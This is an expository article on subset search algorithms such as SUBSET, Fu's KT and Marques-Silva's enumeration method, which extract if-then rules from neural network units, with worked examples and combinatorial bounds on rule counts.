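# Subset search algorithms for extracting if-then rules from a neural network's weights

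## What a unit computes and what counts as a rule for it

Subset search algorithms turn a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. They work on one unit, or artificial neuron, at a time. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, and switches on when the sum is large enough. The algorithms search for sets of connections whose weights are enough to switch the unit on, regardless of what arrives over the other connections. They write each set as a rule of the form "if A and B and not C, then the unit is on".

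Rule extraction grew out of work on expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules about a narrow subject such as medical diagnosis. Specialists can read and correct such rules, but collecting them is slow, which made learning from past cases attractive. A neural network can learn from cases and perform well, but it produces hundreds or thousands of numerical weights rather than readable rules. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, objected that it is hard to trust a network whose decisions nobody can explain, and hard to apply what it has learned to a related problem. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, thought that trained networks might not reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

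In one of the earliest attempts, Saito and Nakano (*Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model*, 1988) trained a network on 300 patients and found that it diagnosed almost as well as a conventional rule-based system. They compared the knowledge they extracted from it with that of doctors, and proposed a way of extracting rules. Fu (*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, 1991) introduced the KT algorithm and tested it on the detection of wind shear by infrared sensors. He reasoned that it makes sense to extract rules from a trained network if it performs well and robustly. The name "subset" comes from Towell and Shavlik (*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, 1993), who wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a "straw man" to compare with a different method. They described subset algorithms as the state of the art in the published literature, which makes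 SUBSET a serious baseline, but their measurements of it come from a paper that argues for the other method.

### The arithmetic of one unit

Take a unit with $n$ incoming connections; $n$ is its fan-in. Connection $j$ delivers an activation $a_j$, a number between 0 and 1, and has weight $w_j$. The unit adds up the weighted activations, subtracts its bias $\theta$, and passes the difference through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve also known as a sigmoid:

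$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\left(\sum_j w_j a_j - \theta\right)}}$$

The parameter $s$ sets the steepness of the curve and is usually 1. The output is 0.5 when the weighted sum equals the bias, rises towards 1 as the sum increases above it, and falls towards 0 as the sum decreases below it. The bias here is the amount the sum must exceed, following Towell and Shavlik's sign convention. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, adds the bias instead of subtracting it, so in his formulas the same unit has a bias of the opposite sign.

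A small unit will serve as the example from here on. It has five inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, each either true (1) or false (0), with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and −3 and a bias of 8.5. It is on when

$$5x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 - 3x_5 > 8.5$$

If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true and the other two are false, the sum is 12, which is 3.5 above the bias, and the sigmoid gives 0.97. If $x_5$ is also true, the sum drops to 9, which is only 0.5 above the bias, and the output falls to 0.62.

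A rule treats a unit as either true or false, so it can't represent an output such as 0.62. Towell and Shavlik therefore assume that every unit in the trained network is either maximally active, with an output near 1, or inactive, with an output near 0. Each connection then contributes its full weight or nothing, so only the weights matter to the search. They do not consider the assumption very restrictive, because a small change to the logistic function brings it close to a step function. In their own alternative to SUBSET, they set the function's steepness, $s$, to 5 or more, and at $s = 5$ the output of 0.62 becomes 0.92.

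Steepening the curve never moves a unit from one side of the bias to the other. Treating an output unit as on or off therefore changes nothing if the user already reads it as "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, and if the unit's own inputs are 0 or 1. The same treatment can cause errors when applied to hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs. A hidden unit at 0.62 sends 62% of its weight to the next layer, but that weight is counted in full in the rules. A few such discrepancies can switch a unit in a later layer on or off.

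Towell and Shavlik also assume that training does not change a unit's meaning much. Their KBANN program translates a set of approximately correct rules into a network, then trains the network to improve on them. In this translation, input units stand for supporting facts, hidden units for intermediate conclusions, and output units for final conclusions (Shavlik, 1992, *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*). Every hidden unit therefore starts with a name, and a rule extracted after training can use that name only if the unit still stands for roughly the same thing.

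Towell and Shavlik inspected trained networks and judged that the units' meanings are usually quite stable, though they acknowledged that earlier work by Sutton casts doubt on this as a general claim. They also recognised that a meaning is likely to shift when the original rules lack a term that the task requires, because training tends to adapt an existing unit to supply it. A rule extracted from that unit still describes its arithmetic correctly, but the unit's old name is misleading. In a network that starts from random weights, the hidden units have no names to begin with. Craven points out that such networks often spread one recognisable feature over many hidden units, with each unit contributing to several features, so a correct rule about one unit may mean very little to a reader.

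### Rules, and how to test one

A conjunctive rule has an if-part whose conditions must all hold. Each condition fixes one input as true or false, and inputs without a condition may take any value. The rule "If $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$, then the unit is on" has three conditions. It is valid for the example unit only if the unit is on for every combination of $x_3$ and $x_4$ when those conditions hold. A set of conditions with this property is called a sufficient set.

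Nobody has to try all the combinations to find out, because one of them is worse than the rest. Suppose that every unmentioned input with a positive weight is off, so that it contributes nothing, and that every unmentioned input with a negative weight is on, so that it subtracts as much as it can. If the sum exceeds the bias even then, it does so always. Write $P$ for the inputs that the rule requires to be true and $N$ for those that it requires to be false. The conditions are sufficient exactly when

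$$\sum_{j \in P} w_j \;+ \sum_{\substack{j \notin P \cup N \\ w_j < 0}} w_j \;>\; \theta$$

To check a rule, one adds the weights of the inputs it requires to be true and every negative weight whose input it does not require to be false, then compares the total with the bias.

The rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" fails this test. Its two weights add up to 9, but the rule doesn't exclude $x_5$, so the −3 also counts and the total falls to 6, below the required 8.5. Either of two extra conditions would fix the rule. Adding "not $x_5$" removes the −3 and leaves 9. Adding $x_3$ keeps the −3 but contributes another 3, so the total is again 9.

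Both repaired rules are minimal, meaning that each fails the test if any condition is dropped. For "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$", the total is 4 without $x_1$, 5 without $x_2$, and 6 without "not $x_5$", and 6 has already failed. Craven calls such a rule maximally general, since dropping a condition would make it cover more cases, and logicians call its if-part a prime implicant. By contrast, "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$" passes the test with a total of 11 but is of no use, because the shorter rule without $x_4$ has the same conclusion and covers every case the longer one does. The longer rule is subsumed by the shorter, and an algorithm can delete it without changing the meaning of the list.

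The test is exact when the inputs can vary independently, because the worst case is then an input the unit might receive. Often the inputs constrain each other. In the usual coding, as Craven describes it, a feature with several possible values gets one input unit per value. A position in a DNA sequence holds one of four bases, so it takes four input units, of which exactly one is on. If three of the four have negative weights, the test subtracts all three, although no sequence could switch on more than one. Hidden units that feed a later unit cause a similar problem, since some combinations of their activations may never occur. In these cases the test still never accepts a false rule, but it rejects some rules that hold for every input the network will receive, so the accepted rules can have more conditions than they need.

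### Reading weights and running the network

SUBSET and KT both need access to the network's weights, as does the method of Alexander and Mozer, which converts each unit's weights into a symbolic description. Other methods ignore the weights and instead run the network on chosen inputs, record its outputs, and look for rules that fit. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treats rule extraction in this way, as a learning problem in which the network's outputs serve as the correct answers. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a program that uses such queries to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. Because TREPAN needs only outputs, it can also be applied to models that are not neural networks. However, a finite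 sample of outputs does not prove that the extracted rules hold for untested inputs.

Saito and Nakano's method is hard to classify. Towell and Shavlik describe SUBSET as fundamentally similar to it, and both methods search through combinations of conditions. But Saito and Nakano tested each candidate rule by running the network. As Craven describes the procedure, they first ran the network with only the inputs that the rule required to be true switched on. Then they switched on the inputs that the rule required to be false and ran the network again. They accepted the rule if the first run gave the class in question and the second did not.

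This check correctly accepts "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" for the example unit, because the unit is on in the first run, where the sum is 9, and off in the second, where the sum is 6. If the unit had a sixth input, also with weight −3, the rule would no longer be valid, because $x_6$ alone could lower the sum to 6. But both runs leave $x_6$ off, so their results wouldn't change and the check would wrongly accept the rule. The worst-case test would count the extra −3 and reject it.

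Surveys usually classify the methods slightly differently. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Duch separates methods that analyse individual nodes from methods that analyse the function of the whole network, and Craven calls the two groups local and global. Most local methods read weights, but a global method may also do so. Gallant's 1993 method, which Craven reviews, tests rules about the final output by calculating the range of activations each layer could have under the rule's conditions and passing those ranges forward through the weights. This extends the worst-case test to several layers. The method accepts only valid rules, but it can miss the most general ones because it treats hidden units as independent.

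### What the sign of a weight determines

The sign of each weight also determines the form that a condition on that input can take. Activations are never negative, so an input with a positive weight can only raise the sum or leave it unchanged. If a rule for the example unit does not mention $x_4$, the worst case already has $x_4$ off and contributing nothing. Adding "not $x_4$" would leave the worst-case total unchanged, so that condition cannot appear in a minimal rule. Likewise, $x_5$ cannot appear as a plain condition, because the worst case already has it on and subtracting 3. Inputs with positive weights therefore appear only in plain conditions, and inputs with negative weights only in negated ones. Towell and Shavlik credit Fu with observing that this shrinks the search considerably. Each input is either absent from a rule or present in its one possible form, so five inputs give 32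 candidate rules instead of 243.

This holds for confirming rules, which guarantee that a unit is on. KT also searches for disconfirming rules, which guarantee that a unit is off, and for these the roles of positive and negative weights are reversed. "If not $x_1$ and not $x_2$, then the unit is off" is valid for the example unit because the remaining positive weights total only 5, which is too little to reach the bias.

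Since a negative weight can only ever give a "not" condition, it is convenient to make the negated input a variable in its own right. Let $y_5 = 1 - x_5$, so that $y_5$ is 1 when $x_5$ is false. Then $-3x_5$ equals $3y_5 - 3$, and moving the constant to the other side of the inequality turns the example unit into

$$5x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 + 3y_5 > 11.5$$

The unit is on for the same inputs as before. In general, the conversion makes every negative weight positive, replaces its input with the negation, and raises the threshold by the total size of the changed weights. Each unmentioned input then contributes zero in the worst case, so testing a rule only requires adding the weights of its conditions and comparing the sum with the threshold. For "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" the sum is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, which is above the threshold by 0.5, as in the original form. A rule for the unit is now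 any set of conditions whose weights, chosen from 5, 4, 3, 2 and 3, add up to more than 11.5.

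## Listing every rule for one unit, and how many there can be

The most direct way to find a unit's rules is to try every set of conditions in order of size. In Towell and Shavlik's description, the search first checks whether any single connection is enough to exceed the bias, then tries pairs and larger sets. Every set that passes becomes a rule, and the algorithm deletes the subsumed rules at the end. This is called a breadth-first search because it finishes all the sets of one size before it starts on the next.

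In the converted form of the example unit, the conditions $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and "not $x_5$" have weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 3, and a set passes if its weights add up to more than 11.5. No single condition or pair passes, since the heaviest pair totals only 9. Of the ten sets of three, only "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$" and "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" pass, each with a total of 12. Two others fall just short at 11. All five sets of four conditions pass, as does the set of all five. In total, the search tests 31 sets and accepts eight.

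Four of the eight are redundant, because three of the sets of four contain an accepted set of three, and the set of five contains all the others. Deleting these four leaves the unit's four minimal rules. In the table below, each input pattern gives the values of $x_1$ to $x_5$ in order, so 11000 means that only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true.

| If-part of the rule | Sum of weights | Input patterns it covers |
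|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 12 | 11100, 11101, 11110, 11111 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$ | 12 | 11000, 11010, 11100, 11110 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ | 13 | 10110, 11110 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$ | 12 | 01110, 11110 |

The rules overlap, but together they cover eight different patterns, and these are exactly the patterns, out of 32, that switch the unit on.

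The number of sets that passed the test equals the number of patterns that switch the unit on, eight in each case, because each input pattern corresponds to the set of conditions it satisfies. In the converted form, the weights of those conditions add up to the unit's sum, so the unit is on exactly when the set is sufficient. Every sufficient set contains a minimal one, which can be found by dropping conditions until no more can be removed. Each pattern that switches the unit on therefore satisfies at least one minimal rule, and no pattern that leaves it off satisfies a valid rule. For any unit with true-or-false inputs, the full list of minimal rules describes exactly when the unit is on.

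The algorithm can find subsumed rules without comparing rules with one another, by subtracting the lightest weight in each set and testing the remainder. If a set fails without its lightest condition, it also fails without any heavier one, so this one test shows whether the set is minimal. For example, the set "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$" totals 14 and still passes with 12 when $x_4$ is removed, so it is not minimal.

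Towell and Shavlik illustrate the search with a unit A that has four inputs, B, C, D and E. The connections from B, C and D all have the same weight, and the connection from E has the negative of that weight. The search finds five rules. One of them requires all four conditions, B, C, D and "not E", and the other four each leave out one of these conditions. The longest rule is subsumed, which leaves four:

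- B and C and D
- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E

This happens whenever the bias is at least as large as the shared weight but less than twice as large. Towell and Shavlik point out that the four rules can be written as one: A is on if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold. They objected that SUBSET's long lists tend to hide such structure. The example unit has no equally simple summary, because the number of conditions that hold does not determine whether it is on. The three conditions $x_1$, $x_2$ and "not $x_5$" are enough, but $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are not.

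### How long the search takes

With $n$ inputs there are $3^n$ possible conjunctions, since a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. The signs of the weights reduce this to $2^n$, or from 243 to 32 for the example unit. This is because if switching an input on can never turn a Boolean function from true to false, no minimal rule of the function negates that input. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) contains a proof. The converse also holds, as does the corresponding statement for inputs that can only turn the function off. Functions in which every input acts in only one direction are called unate, and according to the manual of GAP, a computer algebra system, every threshold function is unate.

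For 20 inputs, the signs cut the number of candidates from about 3.5 billion to about 1 million, but each further input still doubles the number. One of Towell and Shavlik's test problems was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. Their network had 228 input units, and a unit connected to all of them would have $2^{228}$ sets of conditions, or about $4 \times 10^{68}$. They concluded that subset search can be expected to reproduce a network exactly only if the network is simple and the problem is small.

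An extra input doubles the work even when it has no effect. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, give an example with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1, in which the unit switches on when the sum is at least 29. Any three of the first six inputs are enough, but no two are, even with the seventh, because the largest such total is 24. The seventh input therefore appears in no minimal rule, but including it raises the number of sets that a breadth-first search must test from 63 to 127.

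A search can also take many tests to find a single rule. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of 19.5. The unit turns on only when every input is on, so it has one rule with 20 conditions. Breadth-first search finds this rule on its last test, after rejecting 1,048,574 smaller sets.

If the bias is lowered to 0.5, any one input is enough, and the search finds all 20 minimal rules in its first 20 tests. In the simple form that Towell and Shavlik describe, it then accepts the other 1,048,555 sets and has to delete them all. A program could avoid this by skipping any set that contains an accepted rule. Skipping doesn't help for the unit with a bias of 19.5, because no set passes until the end of the search.

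The usual statements of the problem give the number of candidate subsets, not the number of rules a unit has. Towell and Shavlik write that the work of finding all the subsets grows with the number of possible subsets, and *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* gives that number as 2 to the power of the number of inputs. A faster search could test fewer subsets, but it would still have to write out every rule.

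### How long the answer can be

The answer can be enormous too. Give a unit 20 inputs of weight 1 and a bias of 10.5, so that it switches on when at least 11 inputs are true. Every set of 11 inputs is sufficient, and none of them can lose a member, so each one is a minimal rule. Their number is

$$\binom{20}{11} = 167{,}960$$

Since all of these rules have the same length, none subsumes another, so none can be deleted. Reading the list at one rule a second without a break would take almost two days, although the rules together just mean "at least 11 of the 20 inputs are true". The list of disconfirming rules would be even longer, because the unit is off whenever at least 10 inputs are false, which gives $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ rules.

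That last number is also the maximum number of minimal rules for any unit with 20 inputs. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that a collection of subsets of $n$ things can have at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ members if no subset in it contains another. The collection of every subset of half the things (rounded down if $n$ is odd) reaches this limit. The limit applies to a unit's minimal rules because a rule that contains another is subsumed by the shorter one, and so isn't minimal.

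A short proof uses the different orders in which one could add the conditions. There are $n!$ orders for $n$ conditions. Say that an order passes through a rule with $k$ conditions if those conditions are the first $k$ in the order. There are $k!$ ways to arrange the rule's own conditions and $(n-k)!$ ways to arrange the rest, so $k!\,(n-k)!$ orders pass through it. No order can pass through two minimal rules, since the shorter one would then be part of the longer one. If $|R|$ is the number of conditions in rule $R$, it follows that

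$$\sum_R |R|!\,(n-|R|)! \;\leq\; n!$$

Dividing both sides by $n!$ gives

$$\sum_R \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|R|}} \;\leq\; 1$$

The middle binomial coefficient is the largest, so each rule contributes at least $1/\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ to this sum. The sum cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ rules.

The example unit's five inputs can be arranged in 120 orders. Twelve pass through each of the two rules with three conditions and 24 through each of the two rules with four, for a total of 72. By the theorem, a unit with five inputs can have at most ten minimal rules, and the example unit has four. Liu and colleagues give a unit that reaches the limit. It has weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and switches on when the sum is at least 0.8. It takes any two inputs to switch the unit on, so a list of conjunctions needs all ten pairs.

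As $n$ grows, the limit approaches $2^n\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is not much smaller than the number of candidate sets, $2^n$. In the worst case, more than one candidate set in six is a minimal rule with 20 inputs, and about one in 13 with 100 inputs, which is about $10^{29}$ rules.

Threshold units are still simpler than arbitrary Boolean functions. Sloan, Szörényi and Turán (2005), in *On k-term DNF with the largest number of prime implicants*, report that an arbitrary function of $n$ inputs can have on the order of $3^n/n$ minimal rules, and at most on the order of $3^n/\sqrt{n}$. Such a function can use an input as a plain condition in one rule and a negated condition in another, but each input to a threshold unit has a weight with only one sign, so it can appear in only one of these forms. This lowers the base of the exponential from 3 to 2.

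### Why no list of conjunctions is shorter

For some Boolean functions, the list of all minimal rules is longer than necessary, because the rules overlap and a smaller selection covers the same patterns. For example, the function "if $x$ then $y$, otherwise $z$" has three minimal rules: "$x$ and $y$", "not $x$ and $z$", and "$y$ and $z$". The first two cover every case in which the function is true, so the third is unnecessary, although neither of the others subsumes it. Sloan and colleagues describe functions that $k$ conjunctions are enough to express but that have $2^k - 1$ minimal rules, so a function that needs only ten conjunctions can have 1,023 minimal rules.

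A single threshold unit cannot compute "if $x$ then $y$, otherwise $z$", because $x$ would have to help switch the unit on in one case and off in another. When each input acts in only one direction, every minimal rule is necessary, because each covers a pattern that no other minimal rule covers.

This pattern makes every condition in the rule true and every other available condition false. For "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$", $x_4$ and "not $x_5$" are false, so $x_5$ is true and the pattern is 11101. The unit is on because the sum of 9 exceeds the bias of 8.5. The table shows that none of the other three rules covers this pattern. The patterns for those rules, in table order, are 11000, 10110 and 01110.

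Suppose a different list of conjunctions for the same unit contains one that covers 11101. That conjunction cannot include "not $x_5$" or require $x_4$ to be true, because $x_5$ is true and $x_4$ is false in this pattern. It may require $x_4$ to be false or $x_5$ to be true, but these conditions never help switch the unit on, so the conjunction would still be valid without them. Only $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can help, and because the old rule is minimal, the conjunction must include all three. The new conjunction is therefore the old rule, possibly with superfluous conditions added.

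The same argument applies to every minimal rule of every unit. Any exact list must contain a separate conjunction for each minimal rule, at least as long as the rule itself. The minimal rules therefore form the shortest possible DNF, whether one counts conjunctions or conditions, and no other DNF is as short. *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals* contains this result in general form for monotone functions, in which switching an input on never turns the function off. Converting a threshold unit's negative weights makes the unit monotone.

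Any program that returns an exact list of conjunctions for the unit with 20 equal weights and a bias of 10.5 must therefore return at least 167,960 of them, however well it searches. Liu and colleagues claim more broadly that large outputs are inevitable whenever exact rules take the form of Boolean functions. The argument from separate patterns does not establish this, because it covers only conjunctions joined by "or", and forms that nest or count conditions can be much shorter.

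The argument also assumes that every input pattern can occur. In DNA data, for example, only one of the four inputs for each position is on at a time, so many of the patterns that make a rule necessary never occur. A shorter list might then match the unit's output on every possible input and differ only on impossible ones.

### Finding rules without testing every set

Finding one shortest rule is easy even when listing all the rules is infeasible. An algorithm can sort the conditions by weight and add their weights from the largest down until the total exceeds the threshold. For the example unit, the two largest weights, 5 and 4, total only 9, which does not exceed the threshold, so every rule needs at least three conditions. Adding a condition of weight 3 brings the total to 12, which is enough. The conditions $x_3$ and "not $x_5$" both have weight 3, so either can complete the rule.

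Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues proved in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) that this method always gives a shortest rule. If a shortest rule leaves out the heaviest condition, replacing one of its conditions with the heaviest keeps the length the same and cannot lower the total, so the result is also a shortest rule. Repeating the swap with the second-heaviest condition, then the third, eventually gives the set that the method picks.

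The task resembles the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different sizes and values and is hard in general. Here every condition has the same size, because only the number of conditions matters, so the simple method is exact. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows roughly as $n \log n$.

Marques-Silva and colleagues looked for the reasons behind individual decisions of a linear classifier, a model that, like a unit, adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cutoff. Their worked example is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds a score for each feature. It predicts a listener's age group from which of four radio stations the listener likes. For a listener who likes the first and third stations but not the second and fourth, it predicts "young". These four facts have weights of 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, in station order, and a set of them is sufficient if its weights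 add up to more than 12.26. The two largest weights add up to 12.33, so liking the first station and disliking the second guarantee the prediction, whatever the listener thinks of the other two.

With more than two possible answers, the simple method is no longer guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) applies the same kind of search to computer vision models that choose among several classes. A sufficient set must keep the chosen class ahead of every rival, and a feature that counts heavily against one rival may count for little against another, so there is no single order of weights to follow. Mixed-integer linear programming, a general and potentially slow optimisation technique, can still find the smallest set exactly, but *OPTIMUS-Prime* also proposes faster rules of thumb. One starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one that contributes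 least to the total lead over the rivals.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also showed how to list all the minimal rules without testing every set. Their algorithm sorts the conditions from heaviest to lightest, then takes each in turn, first including it and later going back to try without it. It records a rule as soon as the total exceeds the threshold, and abandons a line of search when adding all the remaining weights would not bring the total above the threshold.

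On the example unit, in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, "not $x_5$", $x_4$, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It includes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, reaches 12, and records the first rule.
2. It goes back and leaves out $x_3$. Adding "not $x_5$" to $x_1$ and $x_2$ again gives 12, which is the second rule.
3. It leaves out "not $x_5$" as well. Only $x_4$ remains, which could raise the total from 9 to 11 at most, so it abandons this line.
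4. It leaves out $x_2$ but keeps $x_1$. The total exceeds the threshold only after it has added all three remaining conditions, which gives 13 and the third rule.
5. It leaves out $x_1$. The other four conditions add up to 12, so it needs all of them, and they form the fourth rule.

Every rule that the algorithm records is minimal, so it has nothing to delete at the end. The last condition added always has the smallest weight in the set, and without it the total was not yet above the threshold. Removing any other condition would lower the total by at least as much. The algorithm also checks the remaining weights before following a line of search, so it never follows one that contains no rule. After the initial sort, the time between one rule and the next is at most proportional to the number of inputs. For the unit that needs all 20 of its inputs, the algorithm adds them one at a time and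 finds the only rule in 20 steps, while breadth-first search needs more than a million tests.

The proof concerns the reasons for one decision, so the rules it lists use only conditions that hold for a single input pattern. To obtain all the rules for a unit, one can choose the pattern in which every positively weighted input is on and every negatively weighted input is off, since it satisfies every available condition. For the example unit, this pattern is 11110, which all four rules in the table cover.

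Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their program on naive Bayes classifiers they had trained on 37 public datasets. The program listed up to a million minimal sets of reasons for each of 94,174 decisions, taking 0.23 seconds per decision on average and never more than 12 seconds. A decision had about 29,000 minimal sets on average, and some had at least a million. Long lists therefore occur with models trained on real data as well as in examples constructed with equal weights, although these classifiers were not units from a neural network. An earlier exact method, which first converts the whole classifier into a kind of decision diagram, completed the conversion for only nine of the 37 datasets within limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

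This efficiency depends on the weights and does not extend to every unate function, meaning one whose inputs each act in one direction only. *GAP*'s manual notes that some unate functions are not threshold functions, such as "$x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$ and $x_4$". If the weights of both pairs exceeded the threshold, all four weights would total more than twice the threshold. Then either $x_1$ and $x_3$ or $x_2$ and $x_4$ would also have to exceed it, but the function is false for both of those pairs. Without weights to add up, a program has no equally quick way to check whether a branch of the search still contains a rule. According to the summary in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021), finding one minimal rule takes polynomial time for monotone functions in general, but there is evidence that no algorithm can list them all with only a polynomial delay between one and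 the next.

For threshold units, even a fast search can be impractical because there can be too many rules to list. Listing the rules for a unit with 100 equal weights that needs 50 of its inputs would take about $3 \times 10^{15}$ years at a million rules a second. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for converting a unit into an exact Boolean function has the same problem. It splits the problem into two cases, based on the input with the largest weight. Either that input is on and the others have to make up the rest of the threshold, or the others have to reach the whole threshold by themselves. It then treats each case in the same way, unless it recognises a form with a compact description. The stated worst-case time grows as $2^n$, apart from polynomial factors, but it is polynomial in the size of the function that the algorithm writes out.

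## Fu's KT algorithm, step by step

Fu's KT algorithm avoids very long lists by looking only for short rules. It also searches in two stages, first through the inputs that help to switch a unit on and then through those that hold it back. KT is short for Knowledgetron, the name Fu (1991) gave the program in *Translating neural networks into rule-based expert systems*. *Translation of a neural network into a rule-based expert system*, a patent Fu applied for in the same year, explains the procedure step by step. A secondary account, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, cites Fu's 1994 textbook and mentions the same two ways of containing the search, by limiting its depth and by using the weights to cut off branches.

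### Preparing the network

KT adds a step to the network's training. After ordinary training by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce a network's errors, the program keeps a fixed number of the largest weights into each unit, whatever their sign, and sets the rest to zero. Fu's example is a unit with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, of which the program keeps the last four. He suggests that in practice one might keep seven. A unit with seven remaining inputs has only 128 candidate sets of conditions, however many inputs it had at first. However, small weights can matter in combination. The three removed in Fu's example add up to 0.4, almost as much as the smallest weights the program keeps, which are 0.5.

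The program then merges hidden units that duplicate each other. It treats each unit's incoming weights as a vector and calculates the cosine of the angle between two units' vectors. If the cosine is close to 1, the weights follow nearly the same pattern, and the program replaces the two units with one whose incoming and outgoing weights are the averages of theirs. Averaging the outgoing weights weakens the signal to the next layer. For example, two duplicates with outgoing weights of 2 each contribute a total of 4 when both are on, but their replacement contributes only 2.

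A second round of backpropagation can compensate for these changes. The rules KT extracts therefore describe the retrained network, which may behave differently from the original.

### When a unit counts as on or off

KT interprets a unit's output using two levels, α (between 0 and 0.5) and β (between 0.5 and 1). An output above β confirms the unit's concept, an output below α disconfirms it, and KT draws no conclusion from an output between the two. Fu gives α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 as possible levels for output units, and α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 for hidden units.

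For a unit with bias $\theta$ and steepness $s$, an output above β means that

$$\text{weighted sum} > \theta + \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

so raising β has the same effect on the search as raising the bias. With $s = 1$ and the hidden-unit levels, the example unit needs a sum above about 8.9 for a "yes" and below about 8.1 for a "no". All its sums are whole numbers, so none falls between the two, and KT treats the unit exactly as a threshold unit.

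The stricter levels of 0.9 and 0.1 require sums above about 10.7 and below about 6.3, respectively. Nine of the 32 input patterns have sums from 7 to 10, and KT leaves them undecided. Of the eight patterns that switch the unit on, only four still count as a "yes". The unit then has three confirming rules instead of four, each with four conditions.

Fu describes the choice as a trade-off between levels near 0.5, which produce more general rules that may be "noisy", and extreme levels, which produce more specific and restrictive rules. One source of noise is the hidden layer, where a β of 0.6 turns an output of 0.62 into a full "yes". The rest of the example uses 0.6 and 0.4, which make the results comparable with the complete list of rules.

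### Confirming rules

Fu calls an input to a unit a positive attribute if its weight is positive and a negative attribute if its weight is negative. The same input can be a positive attribute for one unit and a negative attribute for another. KT finds confirming rules with two procedures. The first, EXPLORE-POS, looks for sets of positive attributes that would switch the unit on if every negative attribute were off. The second, NEGATE-NEG, adds "not" conditions on negative attributes to each set until the unit stays on regardless of the unmentioned inputs.

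In the example unit, $x_5$ is the only negative attribute. With $x_5$ off, no single positive attribute passes, and the only pair that passes is $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a sum of 9. All four sets of three pass, and so does the set of all four, so EXPLORE-POS returns six sets.

NEGATE-NEG now treats $x_5$ as on, which lowers every sum by 3. The set "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$" still reaches 9 and the set of four reaches 11, so both become rules unchanged. The other sets drop to 8 or less, so each needs the extra condition "not $x_5$". This gives six valid rules, of which two are redundant: "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$", and "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_4$ and not $x_5$". Deleting them leaves the same four minimal rules that the breadth-first search found.

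EXPLORE-POS has to keep some sets that contain others. The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ needs "not $x_5$", but the set $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ does not, so they lead to different minimal rules. Discarding the set of three as an unnecessarily long version of the pair would lose one of those rules. Fu notes that a longer set of positive attributes may need a different combination of "not" conditions, in which case neither rule subsumes the other.

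Fu also works through part of a small example. A unit has three positive attributes, P1, P2 and P3, with weights 0.05, 0.09 and 0.03, and three negative ones, N1, N2 and N3, with weights −0.05, −0.01 and −0.01. The bias is 0, β is 0.9, and the steepness is 20, so even these small weights can bring the output close to 1. With all the negative attributes off, P1 and P2 give an output of 0.94, so EXPLORE-POS accepts them. With all the negative attributes on, the output would be only 0.80, which is below β. Adding "not N1" raises the worst case to 0.92, so NEGATE-NEG returns the rule "P1 and P2 and not N1".

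### What the search skips

Both procedures build their sets one condition at a time. They drop any set they have already reached in a different order, and any set with conflicting conditions, such as two different cap shapes for the same mushroom. Dropping a conflicting set is safe as long as the conflict is real, because no real case could satisfy the resulting rule. The user can declare conflicts between inputs in advance. For hidden units, KT can deduce conflicts by theorem proving once it has found what each unit requires. It works from the layer nearest the inputs towards the output, so that ruling out implausible combinations in one layer can shorten the search in the next.

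EXPLORE-POS stops adding attributes to a set once the set would switch the unit on even with the negative attributes on, because a longer set could only produce a subsumed rule. When negative attributes are mutually exclusive, like the bases at a DNA position, Fu counts only the strongest in this test. The plain worst-case test is too strict for such inputs because it counts all of them, though only one can be on at a time. Similarly, NEGATE-NEG stops adding "not" conditions once a rule is valid.

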